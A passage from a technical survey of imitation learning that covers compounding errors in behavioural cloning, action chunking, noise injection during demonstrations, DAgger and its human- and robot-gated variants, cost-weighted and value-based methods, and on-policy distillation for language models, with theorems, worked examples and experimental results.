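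Reweighting cannot help with a state that has no recorded examples, so it does not work in the hard regime. Its practical value is also unproven, because plain cloning already did so well on the usual benchmarks that ALICE had little to improve. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 4,605 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,487, and 3,258 on the one-legged Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and provide little evidence about the compounding errors seen on real robots.

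### Exponential error in continuous control

The quadratic bound is useless for a clone that outputs a steering angle, because the clone will almost never match the expert's exact number, so its error rate ε is 1. Simchowitz and colleagues show this for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1. A learner can use n exact samples to predict such a function to within about 1/n and still have an expected 0–1 loss of 1. The analysis has to use the distance between actions instead, and it has to account for small differences that can grow over successive steps.

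Their main theorem shows how fast, even in systems that look easy. It assumes the following:

- The learner has n demonstrations of T steps. It does not know the dynamics and cannot practise or ask questions.
- The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.
- The learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state. Any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

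There is a family of such problems in which a suitable method achieves an expected error of order ε_n = n^(−s/k) on the expert's states. Here s ≥ 2 and k are whole numbers that set how hard the expert is to learn. For every method that returns a policy of the kind described, however, some problem in the family has an expected extra cost of at least

C₂ · min{1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M limit the policy's slope and curvature, and C₂ depends only on s and k. The error ε_n is a sum over all T steps, and the quadratic bound multiplies such a sum by T. Constants aside, the exponential factor is 131 against 100 for 100 steps, and about 17,300 against 200 for 200 steps. This holds however the method uses the demonstrations, so inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction does not escape it.

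The proof relies on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, x and y, and in the relevant demonstrations x is always zero. The learner can copy the expert's response to y, but has to guess a response to x. Let a be the amount that this response adds to the next x for each unit of x. For one choice of constants, the next value of x is

- (1.5 + a)x in system A, where the expert uses a = −1.5
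- (a − 0.875)x in system B, where the expert uses a = 0.875.

Each expert removes an error in x in one step. In system A the error shrinks only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system B only if a lies between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, and even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error grow by almost 19% per step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 41 steps. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, because system B is stable by itself and a link between x and y stabilises system A. Copying the expert's response to y cancels that link. In the experiments, random actions led to smaller final errors than any learned policy.

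The result assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that did could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Policies that are non-smooth, depend on the past or vary their randomness with the state can also escape this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough and the expert corrects disturbances. If the uncontrolled dynamics amplify disturbances, however, the factor can reach 2^T until the cost hits a ceiling, and no kind of policy learned only from the expert's own demonstrations avoids this. That theorem requires the number of state dimensions to grow roughly in proportion to log T.

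### Action chunking

With action chunking, a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when this prevents errors from growing exponentially. The argument requires open-loop stability, meaning that the system damps disturbances even when the policy doesn't react to them.

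1. Suppose the state is a distance e from where it should be when the policy plans a chunk of ℓ actions. The planned actions are then wrong by an amount proportional to e.
2. During the chunk, the policy does not react to new errors. The dynamics damp both the original error and the effect of the wrong actions.
3. By the end of the chunk, the error is at most about K · r^ℓ · e, where r is below 1 and K depends on the policy's slope and the system's stability.
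4. If ℓ is large enough, K · r^ℓ is below 1 and the error shrinks from one chunk to the next.

For example, with K = 5 and r = 0.9, chunks of 16 steps are long enough. A policy that takes a new observation at every step has K · r = 4.5, so the argument gives no guarantee for it. When chunks are long enough, the total squared distance from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The proof also assumes that a stable policy would produce the same chunk in some simulation of the system, which need not be accurate.

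Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task, using a deterministic expert and full state information. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not bring the same gain. The robot's low-level controller tracked the requested positions, which made the system open-loop stable. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, which lacks this stability.

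A popular explanation for why chunking helps is that it shortens the horizon, since a policy that decides every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with delayed policies, which make as many decisions as an ordinary policy but base each one on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tests delays chosen at random at each step. The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated tasks with human demonstrations, using the best chunk length and the best fixed delay for each task.

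| Task | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better without reducing the number of decisions, which is strong evidence against the shorter-horizon explanation. On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovers only part of the gain from chunking, but random delays recover most of it, also without reducing the number of decisions. Trials on a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 attempts per method on each task, showed the same pattern.

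Lazzati and colleagues suggest three reasons why old observations help. First, human demonstrators pause and react late, so the observation from ten steps ago predicted their actions on Libero-90 better than the current one. Second, an older observation comes from a point where the learner had drifted less. In their worst-case analysis with smooth dynamics, a policy using the current state can lose an amount proportional to 2^T ε, while chunks and delays of k steps both reduce the factor 2^T to about (k + 1)^(T/k). Third, a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many delays, so it behaves like an ensemble of predictors. Averaging or sampling from several separately trained networks raised success on Tool Hang to 87.6% and on Transport to 41.5%.

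These findings are consistent with the stability argument, because a delayed policy also depends on the past and so falls outside the exponential lower bound. They also suggest that executing a whole chunk of actions without new observations is often unnecessary. However, most of the experiments ran at 15 to 20 decisions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies could not match chunking, although they improved when they treated five consecutive actions as one.

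### Noise during the demonstrations

If the system itself is unstable, the demonstrations have to change. One way is to disturb the expert's actions during recording so that the expert has to recover. Suppose the car in the lane example carries out the opposite of the driver's choice on 5% of steps. A demonstration then spends about five steps off the lane, each labelled "steer". A clone that learns this label no longer gets stuck outside the lane.

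The record must contain the action the expert chose, not the disturbed action the car carried out. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on HalfCheetah. With large disturbances, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the expert's choices improved the policy. The noisy experts of Sriraman and colleagues also differ in this respect, because their errors go into the labels.

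Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the noise to the mistakes the learner makes. As Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe the procedure, it compares the learner's action with the expert's at each state of a noisy demonstration and averages the products of the differences:

Σ̂ = average of (π(s) − π_E(s)) (π(s) − π_E(s))ᵀ.

This matrix shows which components of the action tend to be wrong, and which tend to be wrong together. DART rescales it to Σ̂ · α/(T · tr Σ̂), where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the diagonal entries and α is a guess at the total error of the finished policy. The expert then gives new demonstrations under noise with this covariance, and the cycle repeats. The expert never has to label the learner's rollouts, but has to control the system while noise keeps disturbing it. If the guess for α is poor, the expert has to repeat the demonstrations.

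Zhang and colleagues argue that fitting the noise is unnecessary. Their method collects data once, adding noise of equal strength in every direction to some demonstrations and leaving the rest clean. The noise enters the system through the actions, as the learner's mistakes do, so the directions in which mistakes grow fastest get the most data. The clean demonstrations matter because noise moves the average path away from the expert's normal one, and a learner trained only on noisy runs can have an error that no amount of fitting removes. If half the demonstrations are noisy, the squared path error is at most of order T/σ² times the squared prediction error, where σ is the noise level. The proof requires a smooth system, an expert that corrects disturbances, and a σ below a limit set by the smoothness.

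On HalfCheetah, this simple noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, a simulated figure with many joints, it was more reliable than either. Stronger noise helped up to a point, contrary to earlier theory. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots, and that some controllers are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply.

Wang and Kantor add noise to the recorded data rather than to the expert's controls. Their Policy-Calibrated DAgger still needs an expert to take over when the policy gets into trouble, so it reduces the need for new labels but doesn't remove it. It shifts states along the expert's recorded corrections and computes actions that lead smoothly back to the expert's path. It sets the noise level using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The method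 measures how much the policy's proposed actions differ from the expert's recorded ones, then simulates mixtures of the two to estimate how far from the expert's path the policy would settle.

The main test used a simulated three-jointed arm in a cluttered plane, with 500 initial demonstrations. Cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Expert corrections alone raised this to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five, while corrections with calibrated noise reached 82.0% and 89.3%. Calibrated noise added an average of 2.8 percentage points over all rounds and came within two points of the best fixed noise level, without a search for that level. The two strongest fixed levels did worse than corrections alone in the last two rounds.

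In a more realistic simulation of a robot arm reaching for an engine lever, one round with calibrated noise gave 68.8% success, compared with 57.4% for corrections alone and 58.0% for cloning. After a second round, success was 63.4%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two correction methods had standard errors of four to six points. The method shifted the recorded joint positions but reused the original camera images, so the two no longer matched exactly. In both tests the expert was a planning program with privileged information about the simulator, so it is unclear how well the method works with human corrections.

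## Asking the expert about the learner's own states with DAgger

Adding noise to the demonstrations exposes the learner to some mistakes, but someone has to guess what those mistakes will be. DAgger avoids this guesswork by collecting the expert's labels in the states the learner reaches.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues state the method in a few lines.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
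2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At every step the program tosses a weighted coin and carries out the expert's action with probability β_i, and the learner's otherwise.
3. Run π_i for one or more episodes of T steps.
4. Ask the expert for its action in every state on the way, whichever of the two was acting. The pairs (s, π_E(s)) form a new dataset D_i.
5. Add D_i to D and keep everything already there.
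6. Train π̂_{i+1} on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performs best in validation.

The usual choice is β₁ = 1, so the first round is plain behavioural cloning and needs no starting policy. After that, β can drop straight to 0, which leaves no parameter to tune, or shrink gradually as β_i = p^(i−1). The theory only requires the average of the β_i to approach zero. A positive β keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that later policies will never visit. Even a small β has a large effect on long episodes, because the choice between expert and learner is made at random at every step. With β = 0.05 and 100 steps, the learner acts alone for the whole episode only 0.6% of the time.

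In the lane example, suppose the first round produces the clone from before, which drifts 1% of the time when on the lane and always when off it. This clone drives in the second round. About 37% of its episodes never leave the lane, so a single rollout may add nothing new. The others end with a long run of states off the lane, and the expert labels each of these "steer".

Suppose also that every available policy drifts at least 1% of the time in each state. More demonstrations would still not determine what the clone does off the lane, but training on the new labels reduces its drift rate there to 1%. The expected number of steps off the lane then falls from 36.6 to 0.99.

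### From the error rate to the total cost

The quadratic bound for cloning uses the error rate on the expert's states. For DAgger, let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states the learner visits. The derivation compares episodes in which the learner hands control to the expert at different times.

1. Let J_t be the expected cost of an episode in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then J₀ = J(π_E) and J_T = J(π).
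2. The difference J(π) − J(π_E) is therefore the sum of J_t − J_{t−1} over all t from 1 to T.
3. The two episodes behind J_t and J_{t−1} have the same distribution of states up to step t. They differ in who acts at step t, and the expert acts from then on in both.
4. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step t, the difference is zero. If they disagree, it is at most the recoverability u, since the expert takes over after that one action.
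5. So J_t − J_{t−1} is at most u times the probability of disagreement at step t. These probabilities add up to Tε, which gives

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε.

In the lane example, u is 1, so the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. The true value is 0.99, slightly lower because a drift at the last step has no consequences.

DAgger has an advantage over behavioural cloning only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the expert needs only a few steps to get back to its usual states, u stays constant as the horizon grows and the total cost is linear in T. But if there is a ditch beside the lane, a car that leaves the lane stays off it whatever the driver does. One drift at the first step then adds 99 to the total cost, so u is nearly T and the bound is back to almost T²ε. The expert's labels in the ditch are correct but don't help, because no action returns the car to the lane. A learner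 that drifts 1% of the time on the lane still spends 36.6 steps off it on average, the same as the clone.

### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

The bound helps only if DAgger finds a policy with a small ε on its own states. That is not obvious, since each new policy visits new states, and a policy trained on the old ones may fail there. The argument comes from online learning, where a learner has to commit to a policy in each round before it sees the loss for that round. Here the loss in round i is

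ℓ_i(π) = the average of ℓ(s,π) over the states that π_i visits.

The average regret compares the policies the learner used with the best single policy in hindsight:

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

A method is no-regret if this quantity goes to zero as N grows, even when an opponent chooses the losses. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds, which is called Follow-the-Leader.

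Follow-the-Leader can fail on some losses. Suppose the learner chooses a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is linear in that number. An opponent can choose slopes of alternating sign that make the leader jump between 0 and 1 and be wrong every time, while any fixed number would lose about half as much. With squared error, the leader is the average of all past targets, so round i can move it by only about 1/i. Strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, provides this stability in general and brings the average regret γ_N down to order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

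Let ε_N be the average loss of the best policy in hindsight on all the states collected. The best policy in the sequence is at least as good as the average one, so its loss on its own states is at most

ε_N + γ_N + a penalty for mixing.

The penalty arises because the expert's interventions changed the states in the data. If β is zero after the first round, the penalty is at most 2ℓ_max/N, where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. If β_i = p^(i−1), this bound grows by a factor of (log T + 1)/(1 − p). With T = 100 steps, that factor is about 11 for p = 0.5 and 56 for p = 0.9.

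After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, the regret and the penalty together add only a constant to the total cost, and the rest is J(π_E) + uTε_N. This assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With only a few episodes per round, the proven guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds, though Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to lower that number.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. The guarantee is also relative to ε_N, which can be large even when cloning fits its own data well. A half-trained robot gets into awkward positions that need complicated corrections, and a simple policy may be unable to fit both those corrections and the normal task. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) proves that on some problems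 cloning converges to the best policy while DAgger may settle on a worse one. This is compatible with the theorem, which bounds DAgger's loss only relative to the best fit to the states DAgger has collected.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger mainly with cloning and with SMILe, a method from Ross and Bagnell (2010). SMILe starts with a policy that always takes the expert's action, then gives each newly trained policy some probability of being chosen, so the finished controller picks at random among many policies at every step. SMILe needs on the order of T² log T rounds for its guarantee to hold.

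In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied joystick positions for images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and a linear controller set the steering five times a second. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Cloning did not improve with more laps, since the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 20 rounds of SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap, partly because some policies in the mixture were bad. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

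The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only image features and chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger covered 2,980 units on average with β set to zero after the first round and 3,030 with β halved every round. With β = 0.9^(i−1), it learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended, as expected from the larger mixing penalty. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do when Mario was against a wall.

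The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own predictions, reached 85.5%. SEARN, an older relative of SMILe, did about as well, probably because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input.

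All these learners were linear, which probably helped DAgger. Laskey and colleagues varied the policy class on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. DAgger clearly beat cloning with a linear classifier, but with deep decision trees the two methods learned at the same rate, even when 30% of the labels were random.

### What labelling asks of a person

The theory assumes that the expert would label a state the same way whether the expert or the learner is in control, but people often don't. In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people trained a robot to push one object clear of a cluster, either by steering it themselves or by watching its attempts and labelling them afterwards. With 60 trajectories each, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on corrective labels 40%. The corrective labels were often inconsistent. A person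 labelling a recording has to predict the effect of a correction without seeing it carried out.

Labelling live can also distort the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that with β = 0 a human driver's steering has no effect. With β between 0 and 1 the car follows only some commands, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers respond by overcorrecting, as pilots can when they set an aircraft oscillating, and these exaggerated corrections go into the training data.

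In their remedy, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe, takes the wheel, returns the car to safety and hands back control. The program records labels only while the expert is driving. The method also measures the learner's uncertainty by how much the actions chosen by several separately trained networks differ. It records this uncertainty at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the values to get a threshold for risky states.

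Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. All methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily, while ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as β fell and the driver lost control more often. Learners that started in states above the doubt threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the clone had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and the human-gated policy had neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

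This control requires the expert to watch constantly and react quickly. The regret argument no longer applies, because the labels cover the expert's recoveries instead of all the states the learner visits. Wang and Kantor note that a long takeover can carry the system far from anything the policy would do, but that human-gated methods tend to do well in experiments. *BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids switching by blending the person's corrections with the policy's actions.

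### Letting the robot decide when to ask

In robot-gated methods, the program decides whether the expert or the learner acts. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the learner act only if its action is close to the expert's and its uncertainty is low. On a simulated pendulum, the closeness test alone gave the learner control in scattered and often dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance. The uncertainty test kept it near states that already had labels. On HalfCheetah, the uncertainty test trained a better learner than the closeness test for any given loss in the combined performance of expert and learner.

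The doubt test treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, an assumption that fails when a task regularly forces the expert to pass close to danger. The closeness test also has a practical drawback, since the program needs the expert's action to run it. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying an action at every time step, so the method makes training safer but doesn't necessarily save human effort.

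Choosing the threshold is a problem for all such methods. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a target instead, such as catching 90% of the robot's mistakes. When the robot is unsure, it shows the teacher its plan. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it as correct for a different command, for instance when the robot reaches for the wrong object. All three responses become training data and also show how often the robot is wrong at each level of uncertainty.

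A threshold learned only from uncertain cases would miss confident mistakes, so the program also queries the expert at random with a fixed probability p. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of the mistakes, the total share caught is σ + p(1 − σ). With p = 0.2, the threshold must catch 87.5% of the mistakes to reach a total of 90%.

Luijkx and colleagues tested the method on simulated tabletop tasks in which a spoken-style text command specifies what the robot should pick up and where to put it. The method matched or beat other robot-gated versions of DAgger while needing considerably fewer new demonstrations from the teacher. It also did better on objects absent from the training commands, because relabelled mistakes had sometimes involved those objects. The approach suits decisions such as where to grasp, but not motor control, because a person cannot review a plan for every motor movement.

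*Reward-DAgger* (2026) asks for help when a model that estimates task progress indicates trouble, rather than when networks disagree. Its performance on the Pick, Put and Remove tasks improved over successive rounds, but two rival gates each matched or beat it on one task, so no single signal has emerged as the best.

Current robot systems use both people and programs as experts. *DeMaVLA* (2026) trains a model to control two arms from camera images and instructions, and records human corrections when the model fails at folding items on real robots. *DreamVLA* (2026) trains a humanoid's policy in simulation, where a second policy trained by reinforcement learning provides the corrections. This removes the need for human labelling, but somebody must first train that expert, which brings back the work of writing a reward.

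### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows how badly this can fail, using the example of a car driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off at once can have a low average error.

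AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains on the expert's cost-to-go instead of the expert's action. The cost-to-go is the total cost from now until the end of the episode if the expert takes over after the next action. To collect one example, the program runs the current policy up to a random step, tries an action, lets the expert finish the episode and records the cost. The next policy learns from all the examples so far to choose actions with a low predicted cost-to-go.

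The resulting guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that vanishes as N grows.

Here ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go of the best policy in the class over the states collected, and ε_regret is the average regret. There is no factor of u because the loss already measures how much each mistake adds to the total cost. This changes nothing in the lane example, where a drift at any step before the last adds exactly 1 to the cost-to-go in either state. If there were a ditch on one side of the road, this loss would teach a learner that cannot avoid all mistakes to make them on the other side.

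This information is hard to collect. Each example requires a stretch of expert control but covers only one action in one state, and someone has to measure the costs, which DAgger doesn't require. Cost-to-go can also mislead a learner much less skilled than the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road. The expert's cost-to-go is lower on the short road, so the learner takes it, even if no policy in its class can stay on that road and several could follow the longer one.

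### What queries buy when cloning is already linear

With the log loss and a policy class that contains a deterministic expert, cloning already avoids the quadratic penalty. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in general when data is measured in episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that this is the wrong unit, because it counts one label the same as a fully labelled episode.

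They analyse a version of DAgger that runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one random state from the episode and updates immediately. With m labels and N candidate policies, its gap is of order uT log N / m. If one query costs as much as C recorded state-action pairs, the same budget buys Cm/T demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is of order RT log N / (Cm), where R is the range of the total reward. Queries have the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. In the lane example R is 99 and u is 1, so queries could have the better guarantee even if each cost as much as dozens of recorded pairs.

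This fits with the earlier lower bound of order T/n for n fully labelled episodes. On the two-state problem behind that bound, Li and Zhang reach the same order with one label from each of n episodes, so labelling the other T − 1 states adds almost nothing there. In simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps, their method often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Each label requires running the policy again, so the method saves expert time but needs many more environment steps.

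Querying the expert also helps when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can query the expert only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function Q_E(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. Q_E is the cost-to-go with the sign reversed, but the learner never observes it and has to infer it from the expert's actions.

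A value function can be much simpler than the policy it evaluates. For example, an expert might pass obstacles on the left or the right depending on the colour of a nearby billboard. A learner copying the policy has to model the billboard's colour, but the value function doesn't depend on it because both sides are equally good.

The algorithm, OVI, starts from the same sum over handover times that gives DAgger's bound. Written with rewards, the gap J(π_E) − J(π), where J now stands for total reward, is the sum over all steps of the average of

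Q_E(s, expert's action) − Q_E(s, learner's action)

over the learner's own states. Q_E is unknown, but if it belongs to a known class, a policy that makes this difference small for every function in the class also makes it small for Q_E. OVI trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the first.

1. For step t, run the policies already trained for the earlier steps, collect a set of states at step t and ask the expert for its action in each.
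2. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
3. Find the function Q in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the current policy's.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s,a)), where η sets the size of the update, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times, and use the average of the K policies for step t.

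Working forwards keeps the problem stable, because the states at step t depend only on policies that no longer change. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the size of any policy class. For a target gap Δ, the bound is of order T⁵R⁴/Δ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. A variant reduces the number of queries to order T³R²/Δ² but does not reduce the number of rollouts.

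Demonstrations alone cannot achieve this. Viano and colleagues construct families of two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. Any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states divided by the target gap. Methods that derive their actions from the value functions can have a gap of at least 1/4 however much data they have.

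A three-state example shows how this happens. The expert knows what to do on either side, so left and right are equally good from the start, but the expert always goes left. The two candidate value functions agree everywhere except on the right. A learner that acts on these values goes right half the time and then has to guess, so it fails in a quarter of episodes. Asking the expert once what to do on the right would show which value function is correct.

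Knowing only the reward function is not enough, even with queries, because the learner cannot infer from the reward which actions lead to rewarding states. The table shows when the amount of data needed can depend on the logarithm of the class size instead of the number of states.

| What the learner's class contains | Demonstrations only | With expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
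| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

Viano and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the learner's network. In four standard control tasks, the expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' networks had the same depth but between 2 and 64 units per layer. They ran 50 repetitions, giving offline methods 10 demonstrations and interactive methods 10 rounds of labels. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI had the best results at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. An offline method based on value functions generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so neither queries nor value functions alone explain OVI's advantage.

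The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover, and network width is only a rough measure of what a class can represent. In a further test on an artificial problem with many equally good policies, OVI matched the expert's reward much faster than DAgger. However, DAgger's episodes moved closer to the expert's and OVI's did not, which is a poor result for OVI if the learner should also act like the expert.

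## Imitating a language model that can be queried

DAgger needs an expert that can label any state the learner reaches, which is hard for a person but easy for a language model. Developers often use distillation, in which a small language model (the student) is trained to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher can respond to any text the student writes. It can also supply the probability it gives to each possible continuation, whereas a human driver could not supply such probabilities for their possible actions.

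### Tokens and turns as actions

As before, the state s_t of a language model is the prompt plus the tokens y₁, …, y_{t−1} generated so far, and the action is the next token y_t. The dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the current state with y_t appended. An episode is one response, so the horizon can be thousands of steps long.

Some models also act as agents that use tools. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn of such an agent as one action. A turn contains reasoning and a command, for instance to open a file, and the environment returns an observation, such as the file's contents. The state is the whole history of turns and observations, so a wrong turn stays in the state even if the agent later undoes its effect on the files.

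Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's responses minimises

the average, over responses written by the expert, of Σ_t log(1/π(y_t|s_t)).

This is cloning's log loss, and language researchers call the resulting covariate shift exposure bias. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes training on fixed expert data as still the dominant approach. On-policy distillation uses the learner's responses instead and minimises

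the average, over responses written by the learner, of Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_E(·|s_t)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. It depends on the order of the two:

- forward KL: KL(π_E ‖ π) = Σ_a π_E(a|s) log(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s))
- reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_E) = Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_E(a|s)).

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL averaged over the expert's states, because this equals the log loss minus a term that does not depend on the learner. The forward KL penalises a learner for neglecting something the expert does, and the reverse KL for doing something the expert rarely does.

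Suppose a lorry blocks the road and the expert passes it on either side with equal probability. One learner chooses at random among left, right and straight ahead, while another nearly always goes left.

| | Left | Right | Into the lorry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Random learner | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Left-going learner | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

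The forward KL is lower for the random learner, which covers both of the expert's routes but hits the lorry a third of the time. The reverse KL is lower for the learner that commits to one good route, which is called mode seeking. The direction of the KL matters only when the learner can't match the expert exactly. If it can, both divergences reach zero at the same policy.

The reverse KL is also easy to estimate, since it averages over the learner's own actions. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a procedure that needs only small changes to a reinforcement-learning program:

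1. The learner writes responses, and the program records the log probability of each token.
2. The expert reads each response in a single pass and returns the log probability it would have given to the same tokens.
3. The difference log π_E(y_t|s_t) − log π(y_t|s_t) serves as the reward for token t.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely.

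The method judges each token only by its own difference, because counting later tokens did not improve results in practice. In one example, a learner treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The expert's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the text before it.

### Where distillation departs from DAgger

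Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for its method, and both train on states the learner reaches. They use different labels and losses, and only DAgger keeps its old data. Li and colleagues compare such methods by writing each one as an update that increases the average of w(s,a) log π(a|s), where w is a weight. The table adds a column for the data.

| Method | Source of states | Source of actions | Weight w | Data in each update |
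|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Expert | Expert | 1 | Fixed dataset |
| DAgger | Expert–learner mixture | Expert | 1 | All rounds so far |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner | log π_E − log π | Latest batch |
| DAgger for agents (Li and colleagues) | Expert–learner mixture | Expert | 1 | Latest batch |

DAgger trains the learner on what the expert would have done, while on-policy distillation grades what the learner did. The difference is large when the learner rarely takes the right action. Suppose the lane clone, once off the lane, steers with probability 0.001, while the expert steers with probability 0.99. A network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Log loss on expert labels pushes the steering score up with a strength of 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989.

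Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, derive the corresponding gradient for the reverse KL. If p and q are the learner's and the expert's probabilities of an action, it is

p · (log(p/q) − KL(π ‖ π_E)).

For steering this comes to −0.0115, so the upward push is about 86 times weaker than with expert labels. The factor p weakens it, because an action the learner rarely takes contributes little to an average over the learner's actions. This weak push is one reason to clone first and distil afterwards, as Thinking Machines Lab does. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order for small models that read images and text.

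On-policy distillation also discards each batch of responses after using it. DAgger's no-regret guarantee therefore does not carry over, because it relies on refitting the policy to all the data collected so far. The agent version by Li and colleagues gets its states and labels as DAgger does, but it too uses fresh data each round instead of aggregating data across rounds.

### DAgger for software agents

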